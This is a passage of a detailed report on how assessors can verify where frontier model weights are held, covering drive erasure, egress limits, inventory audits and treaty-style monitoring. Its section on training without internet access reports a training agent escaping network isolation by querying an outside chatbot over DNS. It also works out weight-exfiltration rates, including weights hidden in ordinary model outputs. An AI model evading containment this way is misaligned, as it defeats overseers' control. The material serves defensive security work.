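According to NIST's announcement of the final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), the guidelines now focus on how an organization should run its erasure program. For most technical instructions, they refer readers to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency (NSA) specifications or another standard the organization has approved. IEEE 2883 specifies which technique to use for each sanitization method on a given kind of drive, and calls the third method "destruct". A developer that cites only SP 800-88 should therefore also name the technical standard it followed.

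Physical destruction can also leave data behind. Hatfield reports that IEEE 2883 classifies shredding and pulverizing as obsolete, because modern drives store data so densely that small particles can still contain a significant amount. Connolly reports that the final NIST guidelines also discourage both techniques for all but the least sensitive data, and no longer accept degaussing as a way to destroy a drive. Even when shown shredded drives, the assessor should ask whether the technique meets the current standard.

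Developers usually can't reach the physical drives behind rented cloud storage. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that destroying the encryption key may be the only practical option there. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026) lists an IEEE recommendation for cloud and virtual storage that was still in development in January.

### When destroying the key is enough

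Cryptographic erase makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key. The data remain on the drive, but nobody can decrypt them. It takes seconds or less, while overwriting a large drive can take hours or days. It works only under certain conditions:

- The system encrypted all the data before it first wrote them to the drive. If someone turned on encryption later, older plaintext may remain in the spare area.
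- The encryption and the randomness of the key are both strong enough, which Hatfield puts at a minimum of 128 bits.
- The owner can locate and destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies held by third parties.

With envelope encryption, destroying the root key in the KMS erases all packages that depend on it, unless a copy of the data key exists elsewhere, either in plaintext or encrypted under a different key. If an engineer once wrote down the data key, the developer's record of the deletion would be genuine, but the claim that the weights were unrecoverable would be false.

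IEEE 2883 also doesn't cover cryptographic erase when the key is stored in a KMS. Hatfield explains that the 2022 standard covers the method only if the key is stored only on the storage device itself. NIST's final guidelines are more flexible and clarify when keys managed elsewhere may be acceptable. A developer who deletes a KMS key may therefore be following NIST's guidance, but cannot claim that this step conforms to IEEE 2883.

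Drives that encrypt everything automatically avoid some of these problems because their keys never have to leave the device. But Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can confirm the key was destroyed by taking such a drive apart, since the data on the chips is unreadable whether or not the key still exists. They thought it too optimistic to trust manufacturers to destroy the key properly, given the bugs in ordinary erase commands. Destroying the key and then erasing every block lets an inspector check at least the second step.

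One drive may also use many keys. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 version of the encryption standard used in most such drives recommends encrypting at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) under one key. A drive that followed this advice would need at least 13 keys for a 14-terabyte checkpoint, and the erase command would have to destroy them all. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's sample manufacturer's statement, the drive can report a successful erase even after finding a defect where it stored a key. The assessor should ask how the developer's drives handle that case.

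Anyone who kept the encrypted data could also decrypt it if the encryption later failed. Connolly notes that the final NIST guidelines warn about this for data that stays sensitive for a long time, with quantum computing as one possible cause. If a model's capabilities would still be dangerous by then, it makes sense to destroy the drives as well as the key.

### What counts as evidence of erasure

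A useful certificate identifies one device and what happened to it. Chandramouli and Hibbard list the manufacturer, model and serial number; the method and technique; the tool and its version; the form of verification; and the name and signature of the person responsible, with the date and place. A certificate for "40 assorted drives" is much less useful to the assessor, because nobody can match it to particular equipment.

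The assessor also needs to know how the developer checked the result. Hatfield's 2022 presentation recommends reading back the whole drive after a clear or purge, or at least a representative sample. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider such sampling unnecessary unless the organization requires it, and rely instead on the tool's completion status and any errors. Suhler (2025), in *Sanitization*, points out that reading a drive through its normal interface cannot check the parts that no longer have an address, which is where remnants are likely to be on an SSD. Suhler, who now chairs the IEEE group, also lists buggy or compromised firmware, faulty software and technicians' mistakes as reasons customers prefer to destroy drives.

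A stronger test is to take apart a random sample of drives that the developer has already erased and read their chips. Suppose the process failed on 5% of 1,000 drives. The chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one failure is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

This works for drives that store plaintext. On encrypted drives, the assessor has to examine how the system creates, copies and destroys keys.

A witness to the destruction can compare each drive's serial number with the list, watch the drive go into the furnace and inspect what comes out. The witness should be independent of the team that wants to clear its stock. If drives wait in a warehouse for three months beforehand, the developer also needs records of who could enter it, since a thief could copy a drive and put it back.

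Even perfect records cover only the devices on the list. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that without tracking from purchase onward, certificates show that particular drives were erased but not that the organization erases all of them. The assessor can test this with a simple count:

drives bought = drives in service + drives in stock + drives destroyed or returned

If a developer bought 20,000 drives, has 17,400 in service and 300 in stock, and can document 2,250 as destroyed or returned, 50 are missing. The serial numbers will show which ones, and the purchase and installation records may show whether those drives ever held weights.

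A certificate also covers only the device, so it doesn't show that every copy of the data is gone. If an engineer copied a checkpoint from drive A to drive B before drive A went into the furnace, the certificate for A is correct, but the model still exists on B. Hatfield points out that destroying any data requires the owner to locate every copy, including backups and temporary files. Experts have not fully settled what a certificate should prove even about the device, and in January 2026 Chandramouli and colleagues still listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitization as an open question.

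### How serious remnants are beside live copies

For most thieves, a live copy is both easier to steal and more complete.

| Source | How much of the model | How long it lasts | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint on shared storage | All of it | Until deletion | One account with read access |
| Snapshot of that storage | All of it | Until the snapshot expires | An account that can restore it |
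| Main memory of a 288-gigabyte GPU | Up to 14% of a 2-terabyte model | Until reuse, scrubbing or loss of power | A program on the same GPU at the right moment |
| Local memory of a GPU | A few megabytes at a time | Until the GPU clears or reuses it | A program on an affected, shared GPU |
| Spare area of an SSD | Fragments, possibly large ones | Possibly years | The drive and equipment to read its chips |
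| Unerased drives from one storage system | Possibly all of it | Years | The drives, from a warehouse or recycler |

An assessor with two weeks should therefore spend most of them on checkpoints, backups and research copies. The assessor should also ask about LeftoverLocals settings on shared AMD accelerators, but that vulnerability is an unlikely way to lose a frontier model. Unencrypted drives that leave in bulk are the main exception, because a thief can intercept them without breaking into the network or setting off the company's monitoring.

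Encrypting weights before they first reach a drive removes most of the risk from storage and retired hardware, as long as the keys are kept elsewhere or the drive destroys them reliably. If the developer has always done this, the assessor can check a sample of certificates and concentrate on the keys. If the developer started only last year, every older drive may contain unencrypted weights. The assessor should ask where those drives are, beginning with complete storage systems that the developer sold, returned or sent for recycling.

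## Measuring how much data could have left

Even a careful search of drives, backups and partners' systems will leave some places unexamined, so an assessor can also ask how much data could have left the places known to hold the weights. If less data left a building over its network than the smallest usable copy contains, no copy left that way. This evidence is mainly useful for judging the history claim, that no copy has ever left the systems of the developer and its partners. It can't reveal a copy that stays inside, like the one on the drive in developer B's cabinet.

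### How long a copy takes to leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It suits model weights because they are far larger than most secrets. A 32-byte key slips through any limit almost at once, but the trillion-parameter model from earlier examples takes up 2 terabytes. The time a thief needs is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

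The 8 converts bytes, the usual unit for files, into bits, the usual unit for network speeds.

| Speed of the connection | 2 terabytes | 0.5 terabytes (4-bit version) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

A thief inside the system can compress the model before sending it, so a developer who calculates with the 2-terabyte file overstates the protection fourfold. Using a full 14-terabyte checkpoint, which includes the optimizer state, overstates it even more, because it gives a transfer time of three and a half years at 1 megabit per second.

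The limits on separate exits also add up. If 20 sites hold the same model and each limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, a thief who takes a different twentieth of the weights from each can copy the 4-bit version in 2.3 days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. They contrast this with leaks over days or weeks, which give staff time to respond, and leaks over months or years, after which the model may have lost its value. A very slow leak may do little harm, but it still makes a custody claim false.

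A rate limit becomes weaker evidence as time passes, because the total data it allows out keeps growing. A limit of one megabit per second allows 10.8 gigabytes a day, or 3.9 terabytes a year, which is enough for nearly two full copies or almost eight 4-bit ones. The assessor also needs a meter that records how much data actually left. If it shows 200 gigabytes for the year, not even one full 4-bit copy could have crossed that connection.

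### Why a busy public service is hard to cap

Suppose a service produces a trillion tokens a day. At about 4 bytes of text per token, its answers total 4 terabytes, as much as two full copies of the model. That is an average of about 370 megabits per second, and any cap has to be higher than that. Rinberg and colleagues similarly find that a 1-terabyte model could leave in roughly a day through about 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic. Sending token numbers instead of text would help a little, cutting the daily total to 2.25 terabytes, because each number takes 18 bits with a vocabulary of up to 262,144 tokens.

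A thief couldn't use all of this capacity, since users would notice if their answers stopped arriving, but the cap must leave room for busy hours. If the cap is twice the average traffic, a thief could send 2 terabytes in 12 hours without displacing any answers, though traffic would visibly double. A thief who added only 1% to normal traffic, or 40 gigabytes a day, would have the 4-bit version in less than two weeks. Demand for a popular service probably varies by more than 1% from day to day, so a traffic graph would not reveal the theft. Checking a sample of the model's outputs can tighten the bound, because answers with weights hidden in them differ from what the model would normally produce.

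### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks unusual. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as more experimental than the company's other new controls, many of which follow established practice elsewhere. To limit outgoing data, Anthropic first had to find out what was leaving its systems and how. It says this work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

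Anthropic did not give a rate. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of the company's network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

This goal depends on detection as well as on the limit, so the assessor needs to know how quickly staff would stop a transfer. If staff stop a transfer running at 100 megabits per second after six hours, the thief has 270 gigabytes, a little over half of the 4-bit version. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and nobody acts for 60 hours, the thief has 2.7 terabytes, enough for the whole model.

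The May 2025 report also leaves two gaps that an assessor should ask about. First, Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, and the weights can leave through a single exempt machine with access to them, even if every other machine is limited. Second, the report requires partners to have equivalent security, but its examples, such as audit logs and penetration tests, don't include egress limits. The copies at Anthropic's cloud partners may therefore have different egress limits or none.

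In the same year, Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the paper by Rinberg and colleagues on stealing weights through a model's ordinary answers, which a limit on outgoing data doesn't prevent when the service is busy. Anthropic described its 2025 controls as a first version, so the assessor should ask for the current rates and the date of every change.

### The physical limit in the SL5 draft

In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave each weight enclave, the isolated zone that holds the weights, so that the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft leaves each organization to set the rate, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The approach assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and the draft requires other controls where that isn't true.

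The draft's network has no outside connections and therefore no public users, so it avoids the problem of a busy public service. The draft is mainly meant for a company whose models largely automate AI research. Such a company could manage with a low limit, since even 1 megabit per second allows about 2.7 billion tokens a day. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest ways to send less, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary, or sending out only the plan of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out. A developer who also sold public access to the same model would need copies outside this network, and the limit wouldn't cover them.

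Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives, with physical safeguards. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities must not be directly connected over a network.

The rule would make it hard to train one model at several sites. In data-parallel training, the sites exchange updates about as large as the weights at the end of each step. For the trillion-parameter model, one exchange would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second. The draft acknowledges that such training "may prove infeasible" or need a very different approach. Its one example, which it calls speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. It leaves open whether long-distance connections could ever be secure enough against a capable state. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, so at least one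 leading developer would have to change how it trains models.

The rule helps an assessor because every large transfer involves a drive with a serial number. The developer can record who packed each drive, who carried it, when it arrived and when someone erased it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes another hardware restriction, data diodes, for sites that only run finished models. These devices let data pass in one direction only. A diode on the incoming connection prevents anything from leaving that way. The model's answers must still leave through another connection, so diodes alone don't limit how much data leaves, but they reduce the number of exits to measure. According to RAND, companies could build such sites today with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because limited connectivity, fixed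 software and restricted physical access make them impractical for general use.

### Training without live internet access

OpenAI has restricted outgoing traffic since at least 2024, when it listed such restrictions among its controls for unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. After the July 2026 incident, it also removed live internet access from frontier training, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, describes this as current policy. Kitson (2026) reported in October, in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, that the models use a stored copy of the web instead.

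日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three layers of isolation. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

These measures should make theft over the network harder, but an assessor can't use them to determine how much data could have left. They are designed to contain models in training, and a cluster without internet access can still be connected to storage systems, the company's other networks and the servers that will run the finished model. The policy also covers only training. Once employees start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞.

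A lapse on September 20 shows why the assessor should also ask about unintended ways for data to leave. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through the cluster's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the work stopped after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added barriers in two independent layers.

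In 2.5 hours, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry 1.1 terabytes, enough for two compressed copies of the trillion-parameter model. At 1 megabit per second it can carry 1.1 gigabytes, which is of little use to a thief. DNS requests are small, so this channel was probably slow, but the assessor should ask OpenAI to estimate the most it could have carried. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, reports that agents testing the company's defenses found new paths to the internet. An egress meter would have missed data sent over any of those paths that bypassed it.

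### What a limit cannot cover

A limit on outgoing data can't rule out copies made before it was installed. If a model finished training in March and the developer installed the limit in June, a thief with a 1 gigabit per second connection could have copied the weights in 4.4 hours at any point in between. Some of the older models whose weights Anthropic has promised to preserve predate its May 2025 announcement. A limit installed partway through a training run is less of a problem if it was in place before the checkpoints became valuable.

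**Physical removal.** Someone who carries a 2-terabyte drive out in ten minutes moves data at about 27 gigabits per second, and no network meter records it. Door searches, drive counts and interviews with staff are the relevant evidence.

**Authorized transfers.** The illustrative training run kept 90 checkpoints of 14 terabytes. Sending each to two other sites means 2,520 terabytes over 90 days, or an average of 2.6 gigabits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second is impossible on that connection unless the developer exempts the backups, and a thief could then try to use the exemption. The assessor can instead compare the meter with the list of approved transfers:

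unexplained data = metered outflow − approved transfers

An extra 2-terabyte copy would add only 0.08% to the total. If the meter is accurate to within 1%, its error could be as large as 25 terabytes, enough to hide 12 full copies. Large transfers should therefore use a separate connection, where the developer can log the exact size, hash and destination of every file. An approved transfer also puts a copy outside the boundary, and the first site's limit doesn't restrict what happens to that copy at the next site.

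The developer being assessed normally sets the egress limit, runs the meter and keeps the records. As with a KMS's access rules, an administrator could loosen a software limit overnight and restore it by morning, and five hours at 1 gigabit per second is long enough to make a full copy. The developer could also hide some exits from the assessor. An egress limit is therefore good evidence against theft by outsiders and most employees, but much weaker evidence that the developer isn't concealing a copy.

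### Records that would convince an outsider

The most useful improvement is a meter that the developer does not control. An outside party could install it on the outgoing connection, seal it and receive its readings directly. The meter only has to count bytes, so it doesn't need to read prompts or reveal trade secrets. Cloud and network companies that bill by volume may already have counts that the assessor can compare with the developer's. If the developer reports 40 terabytes for a month and the network company's bill shows 55, the developer has to explain the other 15. A cloud partner that holds weights is not fully independent, but to hide a false count from this comparison, it would have to falsify its own records to match the developer's.

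The bandwidth limit should be set in hardware that nobody can change remotely, with a record of every visit to the device. The assessor can test the limit by sending a 1-gigabyte file of random data. If the limit is 1 megabit per second, the transfer should take at least 2.2 hours, and the meter should record the full gigabyte. The control catalog behind the SL5 draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, so the assessor can also ask for earlier results.

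A meter on one network connection is little evidence of how much data could have left a building that has three. The assessor should check the network plans against the cables that enter the site and the contracts with the companies that supply them, including the lines used for remote maintenance and backups.

The records should begin before the first training step and have no gaps. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model in a building with one outgoing connection, which has a hardware limit of 1 megabit per second and an independent meter. Over 14 months, the limit alone would have allowed about 4.6 terabytes to leave, but the meter shows only 180 gigabytes, or 1.44 bits per parameter. Compressing the weights that much would probably ruin the model, so the assessor can conclude that no useful complete copy left over that connection. If the developer also sent the finished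 weights to its serving sites on 12 encrypted drives, the assessor still has to account for every drive.

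## Testing the inventory for undeclared copies

A network meter cannot detect a copy that stays inside the building. To find copies missing from the inventory, an assessor has to compare the developer's records, search its storage, question its staff and visit its sites. These tests cannot prove that nothing is missing, but an assessor who knows how often they find missing copies can judge how strongly a clean result supports the inventory.

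### Correctness and completeness

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem when it checks countries' declarations of their nuclear material. In IAEA training slides, a declaration is correct if nobody has diverted the declared material, and complete if the country has no undeclared material. Similarly, an inventory of weights is correct if every listed copy is as described, and complete if no copy is missing.

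IAEA inspectors originally concentrated on declared sites. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons program in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should verify the completeness as well as the correctness of countries' declarations, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three things that inspectors try to detect in most countries, each of which has a counterpart for model weights.

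| What nuclear inspectors try to detect | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|
| Diversion of declared material | Someone copies a listed checkpoint to a place without approval |
| Undeclared production at a declared site | An engineer makes an unlisted compressed version on a listed server |
| Undeclared material anywhere in the country | A copy sits on a system that the developer never listed |

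The IAEA draws separate conclusions about declared and undeclared nuclear material. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more locations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that for 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. An assessor of model weights can likewise report that the listed copies are as described without concluding that there are no others.

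Even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors evaluated all the relevant information they had and found no indication of undeclared material. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance.

The comparison breaks down because uranium is conserved and data are not. Inspectors can calculate how much material a plant should contain:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and losses

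Removing 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a nuclear explosive, creates a shortfall in the accounts. Copying a 2-terabyte weight file doesn't, because the original is still there. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant, both of which make missing material look present. A developer with an undeclared copy only has to keep that copy hidden.

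Stolen weights are also usable as soon as someone loads them on enough GPUs. By comparison, the IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, and it uses such estimates to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion.

Gloria Z suggests that the closest equivalent of nuclear material may be the chips, because a model is only a collection of numbers that anyone can duplicate or carry across a border. Chips and drives can be counted, but a chip count only gives an upper limit on how many copies can run at once, not on how many are stored.

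### Five tests in order of cost

The table starts with the cheapest test.

| Test | Undeclared copies it would probably catch | Copies it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the inventory with other records | Forgotten backups, automatic replicas, versions left over from old jobs | Copies made without a log entry or before the logs begin |
| Scan storage | Weight files on connected systems, even under misleading names | Encrypted files, offline drives, copies held only in memory |
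| Interview staff | Copies that several people know about, including offline ones | Copies that one person made secretly or that a program made unnoticed |
| Plant test copies | None directly, but it measures how many similar copies the scan and alarms would find | Any kind of copy that the assessor did not think to plant |
| Inspect without notice | Drives and unlisted machines on the premises | Copies in homes or unknown buildings, and files that staff delete while inspectors wait |

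Storage logs show where files went, and the backup catalog shows which of them the company backed up. The key management service (KMS) log shows which machines obtained a key, and the job scheduler's records show which machines loaded the model. Comparing the inventory with these records is useful only if the inventory comes from a different source. If a program generates the inventory from the storage logs every night, the two will always match, and both will omit any copy the logs missed.

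Records kept by another company are better still. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours and network use for billing. These records don't cover a developer's own data centers, and each provider records only the activity on its own cloud.

Searching storage for large files is quick because it needs only file names and sizes. Searching by content takes longer but finds altered copies that have new hashes. One method compares 10,000 weights from the original with the numbers at the same positions in a suspicious file. The correlation should be close to 1 for a lightly fine-tuned or compressed copy and close to zero, typically within about 0.02, for an unrelated model. Someone can defeat this comparison by reordering parts of the network without changing what the model does, so the scan should also use measures that ignore order.

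An assessor can usually sample files instead of reading them in full. At 100 gigabytes per second, reading Meta's 240 petabytes of storage for Llama 3 would take 28 days. If the average file were 10 gigabytes, a 1-megabyte sample from each would total 24 terabytes, which would take about four minutes to read, plus the time to open 24 million files. An encrypted copy looks like random data, so the assessor has to ask what each large encrypted file contains and have someone decrypt a sample.

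The assessor should choose which staff to interview, preferably from lists of those who can read weights or administer storage. Suppose five of 400 such employees know about an undeclared copy. If the assessor interviews 40 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is about 41%, and that person still has to mention the copy. Practical questions may work better than asking whether anyone is hiding something. For example, an engineer who is asked how they would restore the model if the main storage failed may name a backup missing from the inventory.

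The assessor plants files that resemble model weights around the company's systems and checks which ones staff or automated monitoring find. The files should contain random numbers or a public model, because planting the company's real weights would create more undeclared copies. Some should have misleading names, and others should be compressed, encrypted or split into pieces. Only a few people at the company should know about the test, and the assessor needs a sealed list of the files so that every one can be removed afterward.

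Inspectors who arrive without notice can compare serial numbers on drives with purchase records, open cabinets and look for machines missing from the network plan. Surprise matters more than it does at a nuclear plant, because at 100 gigabits per second staff can move 2 terabytes to another building in under three minutes, before the inspectors have finished signing in. The assessor should have logs sent continuously to storage that the developer cannot change, so that a sudden transfer or deletion leaves a record.

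An uncooperative developer can frustrate all five tests. According to an article in an IAEA bulletin, inspectors cannot effectively address the completeness of a country's declarations without a high level of cooperation from that country. The same applies to a company that keeps its own logs and controls access to its buildings. If the company refuses access to a building, the assessor should exclude that building from the conclusion and say so.

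### What a clean search is worth

Planted copies give the assessor a number for Bayes' rule. Unlike valid attestations, which left a 20% estimate of a hidden copy unchanged, a clean search can lower it. If the scan finds 18 of 20 planted files, it probably finds about 90% of similar copies, although with so few files the true rate could be nearer 70%. At 90%, a clean scan multiplies the odds of a hidden copy by 0.1:

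0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, or a probability of about 2.4%

But this assumes that any hidden copy would be on a connected system. Suppose the assessor had divided the 20% equally between connected systems and offline drives. A clean scan reduces the first 10% to 1% but leaves the other 10% untouched, so the result after adjusting the total is:

(1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 10 + 80) ≈ 12%

Another scan would hardly improve on this. The assessor would learn more from interviews, drive counts and an unannounced inspection.

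Two searches can also help to estimate how many copies both missed. If comparing records finds 8 undeclared copies and a scan finds 10, with 5 on both lists, a standard estimate from wildlife counts gives:

estimated total = 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16

Together, the searches found 13 different copies, so about three probably remain unfound. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every copy is equally easy to find. These assumptions are reasonable for forgotten files but not for hidden ones, which both searches are likely to miss.

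### Forty listed locations and 43 destinations

Suppose a developer's inventory lists 40 locations that hold a trillion-parameter model. The assessor checks the storage, backup, key-management and scheduler logs and finds 43 destinations that received weights or a key to them. Matching the two lists entry by entry shows that 37 locations appear in both, six only in the logs and three only in the inventory. The developer has to explain all nine discrepancies, even though the totals differ by only three.

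| Where it appears | Discrepancy | What further checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | A storage folder with an unfamiliar name | An old name for a listed folder, so no extra copy |
| Logs only | A second cloud region | The storage system replicates the folder automatically, so this is an undeclared copy |
| Logs only | A research server | A debugging job held the model there for nine days, and deletion records look sound |
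| Logs only | A cloud partner's account | A manager approved the transfer but nobody entered it, so this is an undeclared copy |
| Logs only | A test machine that received 31 gigabytes | A failed transfer left one of the model's 64 shards there |
| Logs only | A rented server that received 500 gigabytes at 3 a.m. | Someone closed the account two days later, and nobody can say who used it |
| Inventory only | A tape in an outside vault | Staff carried it there by hand, so no network log exists |
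| Inventory only | An archive filled in January | The surviving logs begin in March |
| Inventory only | A planned backup site | It never received the weights |

The corrected inventory has 42 locations. The assessor removes the unused backup site and adds the replica, the partner's copy and the stray shard. The research server no longer holds the model, so it matters only to the developer's claim about the past.

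Most of these are ordinary mistakes, and a developer that fixes them quickly may gain some credibility. The rented server is much more serious. The transfer was exactly the size of the model's 4-bit version, so it could have been a complete stolen copy, though it could also have been training data. Until the developer can show what the file contained, the assessor should not accept the claim, even if the other locations check out.

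Someone who asked only about the difference of three could have accepted the replica, the partner's account and the stray shard as a full explanation. Equal totals would not have ruled out an undeclared copy either, because an unused site on one list can offset an undeclared copy on the other.

### Proving that one device is empty

Sometimes the assessor wants to confirm that a particular machine no longer holds the weights. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed a method for this in 2010. They designed it for small devices such as sensors, which may contain malicious software:

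1. The verifier generates enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory and sends it over.
2. A small program in read-only memory, which malicious software cannot change, writes the data to every location.
3. The device sends all the data back.
4. If the data match, the verifier knows that nothing else is left and can install new software.

The proof depends on space. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with room for *n* bits needs all of them to store *n* random bits. If it secretly keeps *k* bits of old data, it has room for only *n* − *k* of the new ones and has to guess the rest:

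chance of passing = at most 2⁻ᵏ

A device that kept just 16 bytes (128 bits) would have about a 3 in 10³⁹ chance of passing, however much computing power it had. Sending everything twice is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also consider a shorter reply, which gives up that unconditional guarantee.

Their proof assumes that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has changed the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help. A device with a network connection could pass the random data to another machine, keep the old data and fetch the answers when needed. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe earlier protocols as "trivially defeated" in that case. Their verifier asks for random blocks in quick succession and times each reply, so that a distant helper would answer too late. They prove that this works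 without isolating the device, as long as communication with the helper is slow enough. In one of their two protocols, the device computes the data that fills its memory from a short seed, so the verifier doesn't have to send it all.

Timing would help less in a data center, where the helper could be in the next rack. Reading a block from an SSD can take around 100 microseconds, and a neighboring server may be able to send the same block from its main memory faster. It would be safer to disconnect the drive and attach it to the assessor's own computer. Even then, an 8-terabyte SSD with 7% more flash than its stated capacity has 560 gigabytes that the computer cannot address, which is enough to hold the 4-bit version of the model. The proof is more convincing for memory whose full size the assessor can verify.

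The proof, like a certificate of destruction, covers only one device, and an engineer may have already copied the contents elsewhere. Testing every drive the developer owns would still miss one that an employee bought privately.

With certified deletion in quantum cryptography, a valid certificate also rules out a second copy, because the recipient cannot copy the quantum states that carry the message. Model weights are ordinary data, which can be copied, so no certificate of this kind can cover them.

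### Keeping weights at a few monitored sites

Researchers who study international AI agreements have to assume that a government might cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They argue that to monitor all use of a model, inspectors need to know of every running copy and confirm that each has the agreed oversight. They consider four ways inspectors could learn of every running copy.

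| Approach | Feasibility according to Scher and Thiergart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weights in the training data center or a few others | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Security must withstand the country that runs the site |
| Control nearly all AI chips | Medium, 2 to 6 years | Deciding which chips to cover, and securing them |
| Encrypt weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them | Not estimated | The chips may not be secure enough |
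| Run a small part of every computation at a monitored site | Speculative | Someone could reproduce the missing part, as with a missing shard |

Scher and Thiergart find the first approach the most promising. It resembles RAND's advice to gather copies on a limited number of systems, but a company protects its weights from outsiders, whereas treaty inspectors also need the weights protected from the company and its government. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest international collaboration on security and expect that inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. Independent meters on outgoing connections could supply part of the evidence.

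Scher and Thiergart also advise building AI data centers away from military installations and other computing facilities, so that inspectors could see more without exposing unrelated secrets. An assessor could similarly ask a developer to store weights in a building that contains nothing else, because it would be easier to open to outsiders than one that also holds customer data.

Two of their proposals, interviews and whistleblower programs, need no new technology, and they rate both as highly feasible within a year. Interviews should take place on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and whistleblowers may need protection as strong as asylum. A comparable arrangement at a company would let employees report an undeclared copy to the assessor without going through their managers. Such reports could uncover a copy that no scan would reach, such as one on a drive in a cabinet.

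Ansari is more cautious about technical solutions and finds that the hardware mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature. He argues that these mechanisms should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA inspections do, rather than impossible. A broken seal on a storage room doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights, but it means the assessor can no longer rely on earlier conclusions about that room.

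Like egress limits, these arrangements cannot rule out copies made before they began. Scher and Thiergart also focus mainly on running copies, while a custody claim covers stored copies too.

### What assessors can see inside the companies

Some developers now give outside assessors much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

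It is less clear whether METR's access extends to weight security. Its assessments cover Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management, and Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR's team like alignment colleagues, who study whether models behave as intended. Custody could count as a safety practice, but testing an inventory requires storage listings, KMS logs and entry to data centers, which someone who studies model behavior may never need.

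Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture leaves the same question open. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists evaluation and red-teaming of models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, but not weight security. According to the announcement, embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which for Anthropic include its ASL-3 protections for weights. An evaluator could cite that statement when asking for the inventory. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

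*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in mid-November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Anyone citing their work to support a custody claim should first check whether the scope includes stored copies of weights.

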